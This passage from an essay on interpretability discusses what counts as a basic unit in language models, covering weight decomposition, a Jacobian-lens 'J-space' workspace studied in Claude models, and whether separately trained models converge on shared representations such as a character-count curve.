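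Decomposing weights has one clear advantage over decomposing states, because it involves a causal test: finding parts that can be deleted without changing the answer on most inputs. Such parts would also be good candidates for what Egan called standing beliefs, which persist while the model is processing something else. If a model stored the capital of Poland in one removable part of its weights, it would satisfy much of propositional modularity.

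A part of the weights is the same for every input, however, so it can't represent the current input or replace the state that records that a line now has 42 characters. And any matrix of weights can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, so this method, too, leaves open how many parts to look for and whether a second attempt would find the same ones.

### Directions that a model is ready to put into words

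In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose a larger unit, a space of concepts that many parts of a model share. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a common workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

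The method chooses directions by their effect on what the model says later. It starts from a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer's state would change if we slightly changed each number in an earlier layer's state. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculated the average

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where h_ℓ,t is the state of layer ℓ at position t in the text, h_final,t′ is the final state at the same or a later position t′, and E means the average over positions and a thousand texts. They then multiplied J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final states into scores for possible next tokens. This gives one direction in layer ℓ for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a direction shows what a state generally disposes the model to say, whatever the current text is about. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

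There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough of these directions added together might produce any state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. If a layer had two dimensions and we allowed only one direction at a time, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, and most of the plane would lie outside it.

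Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's state, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

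The same exchange can work for several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchanges. Exchanges tended to fail when the original direction was only weakly active. In those cases, the model may have been using a different representation of the concept.

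These results show that the directions have effects, but other directions for the same concepts might have worked just as well. To check this, the researchers derived a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but when the model was asked to think of something and name it, swapping this part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. In a similar test on questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from altering the J-space in later layers.

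### Accessible or basic

A model's count of the characters in a line shows that a state can be important without being in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a regular width. While the model continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When they asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

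So the model had information about the line's length in both cases, but it used the J-space only when it had to report the number or work out something else from it. An experiment with passages in Spanish gave a similar result. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

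The J-space seems to be where some information becomes accessible, rather than the level from which the model builds everything else. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states. When the researchers suppressed its ten most active directions at every position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find the odd one out in a list almost as well as before.

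The J-space does have a special role in processing. Later layers amplified its directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplified the output directions of single neurons. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best carried J-space directions from one position to another. When they inserted a concept into the model's state, the model reported it 54% of the time. Switching off these heads reduced that rate to 9%, while switching off other heads did not reduce it.

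Some of this amplification is expected, because the method selects directions for their effects on later layers. But selection alone doesn't explain why a swap that changes the model's reports leaves its continuation of a text unchanged. That contrast is the best evidence that the J-space is a distinct part of the model's organisation.

The lens may also give an incomplete picture of the space. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the lens doesn't show how they are related, so it can't be used to determine whether the model's state has constituents in fixed roles. In the early part of the relevant layers, some dictionary features were amplified even more than the token directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that such features may be closer to the model's real units. Dictionary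 features may therefore include some of those units even if they fail as a complete list.

The layer at which the space begins is also uncertain. The lens produces little meaningful content in roughly the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average effect on the final layer is a poor guide to such early states. If the second explanation is right, more of the model's processing may be accessible than the lens shows.

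Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, exchanged questions with the Anthropic team, which revised its paper partly in response. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes the finding as a "reportable subframe" in the middle layers, meaning a subset of the directions the model uses to represent things. That description fits the evidence better than calling the J-space the basic level.

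### Whether different models share units

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, argues that networks should converge if they discover real patterns, whereas structures they construct would reflect the biases of their design. If separately trained models kept arriving at the same units, we would have a reason to prefer the level at which those units are found, but it is hard to say what has converged.

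The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that better models agree more about which inputs produce similar internal states. Landau and Keren point out that the hypothesis has a weaker reading than its name suggests. The models might be approaching a shared statistical description of their data, which would not require their states to represent reality as it is.

Even perfect agreement of this kind would not show whether units or directions are basic, because rotating a layer's axes leaves the similarities unchanged. The measured agreement may also be partly accidental, since larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. If one direction in a thousand tracked some property by chance, a model with a thousand candidate directions would have about one false match, and a model with a hundred thousand would have about a hundred. After correcting for this, Gröger and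 colleagues still found some local similarities related to particular tasks. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues therefore defend an "Aristotelian" view, on which models share useful structures without converging on a single picture of the world.

The character count may be one of these local structures. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking analysis on open-weight models. It found dictionary features that rise and fall over ranges of positions, like those in Haiku. It also found that automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, so comparing models by such descriptions could miss a feature they share.

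Similar rippling curves appear in models' representations of colours, dates and years. To explain the shape, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its near neighbours in the sequence and repelling the rest. The points settled into a rippling curve without any language or training. Models may therefore share this shape because it is an efficient way to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions. That makes the curve projectable, since we can expect to find it wherever a model has to keep such values apart, but we can't tell from the shape alone whether a curve represents characters, colours or years.

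Transferring a state between two models would be a stronger test of shared units than comparing the shapes of their curves. We could use counts up to 100 to find the rotation and scaling that best match one model's curve to the other's. We would then convert the first model's state for 130 characters in the same way and put it into the second model. If the second model broke its lines as though the current line had 130 characters, the two models would share a unit that works in both. If matching the models neuron by neuron failed the same test, that would be evidence for preferring the curve to the neurons.
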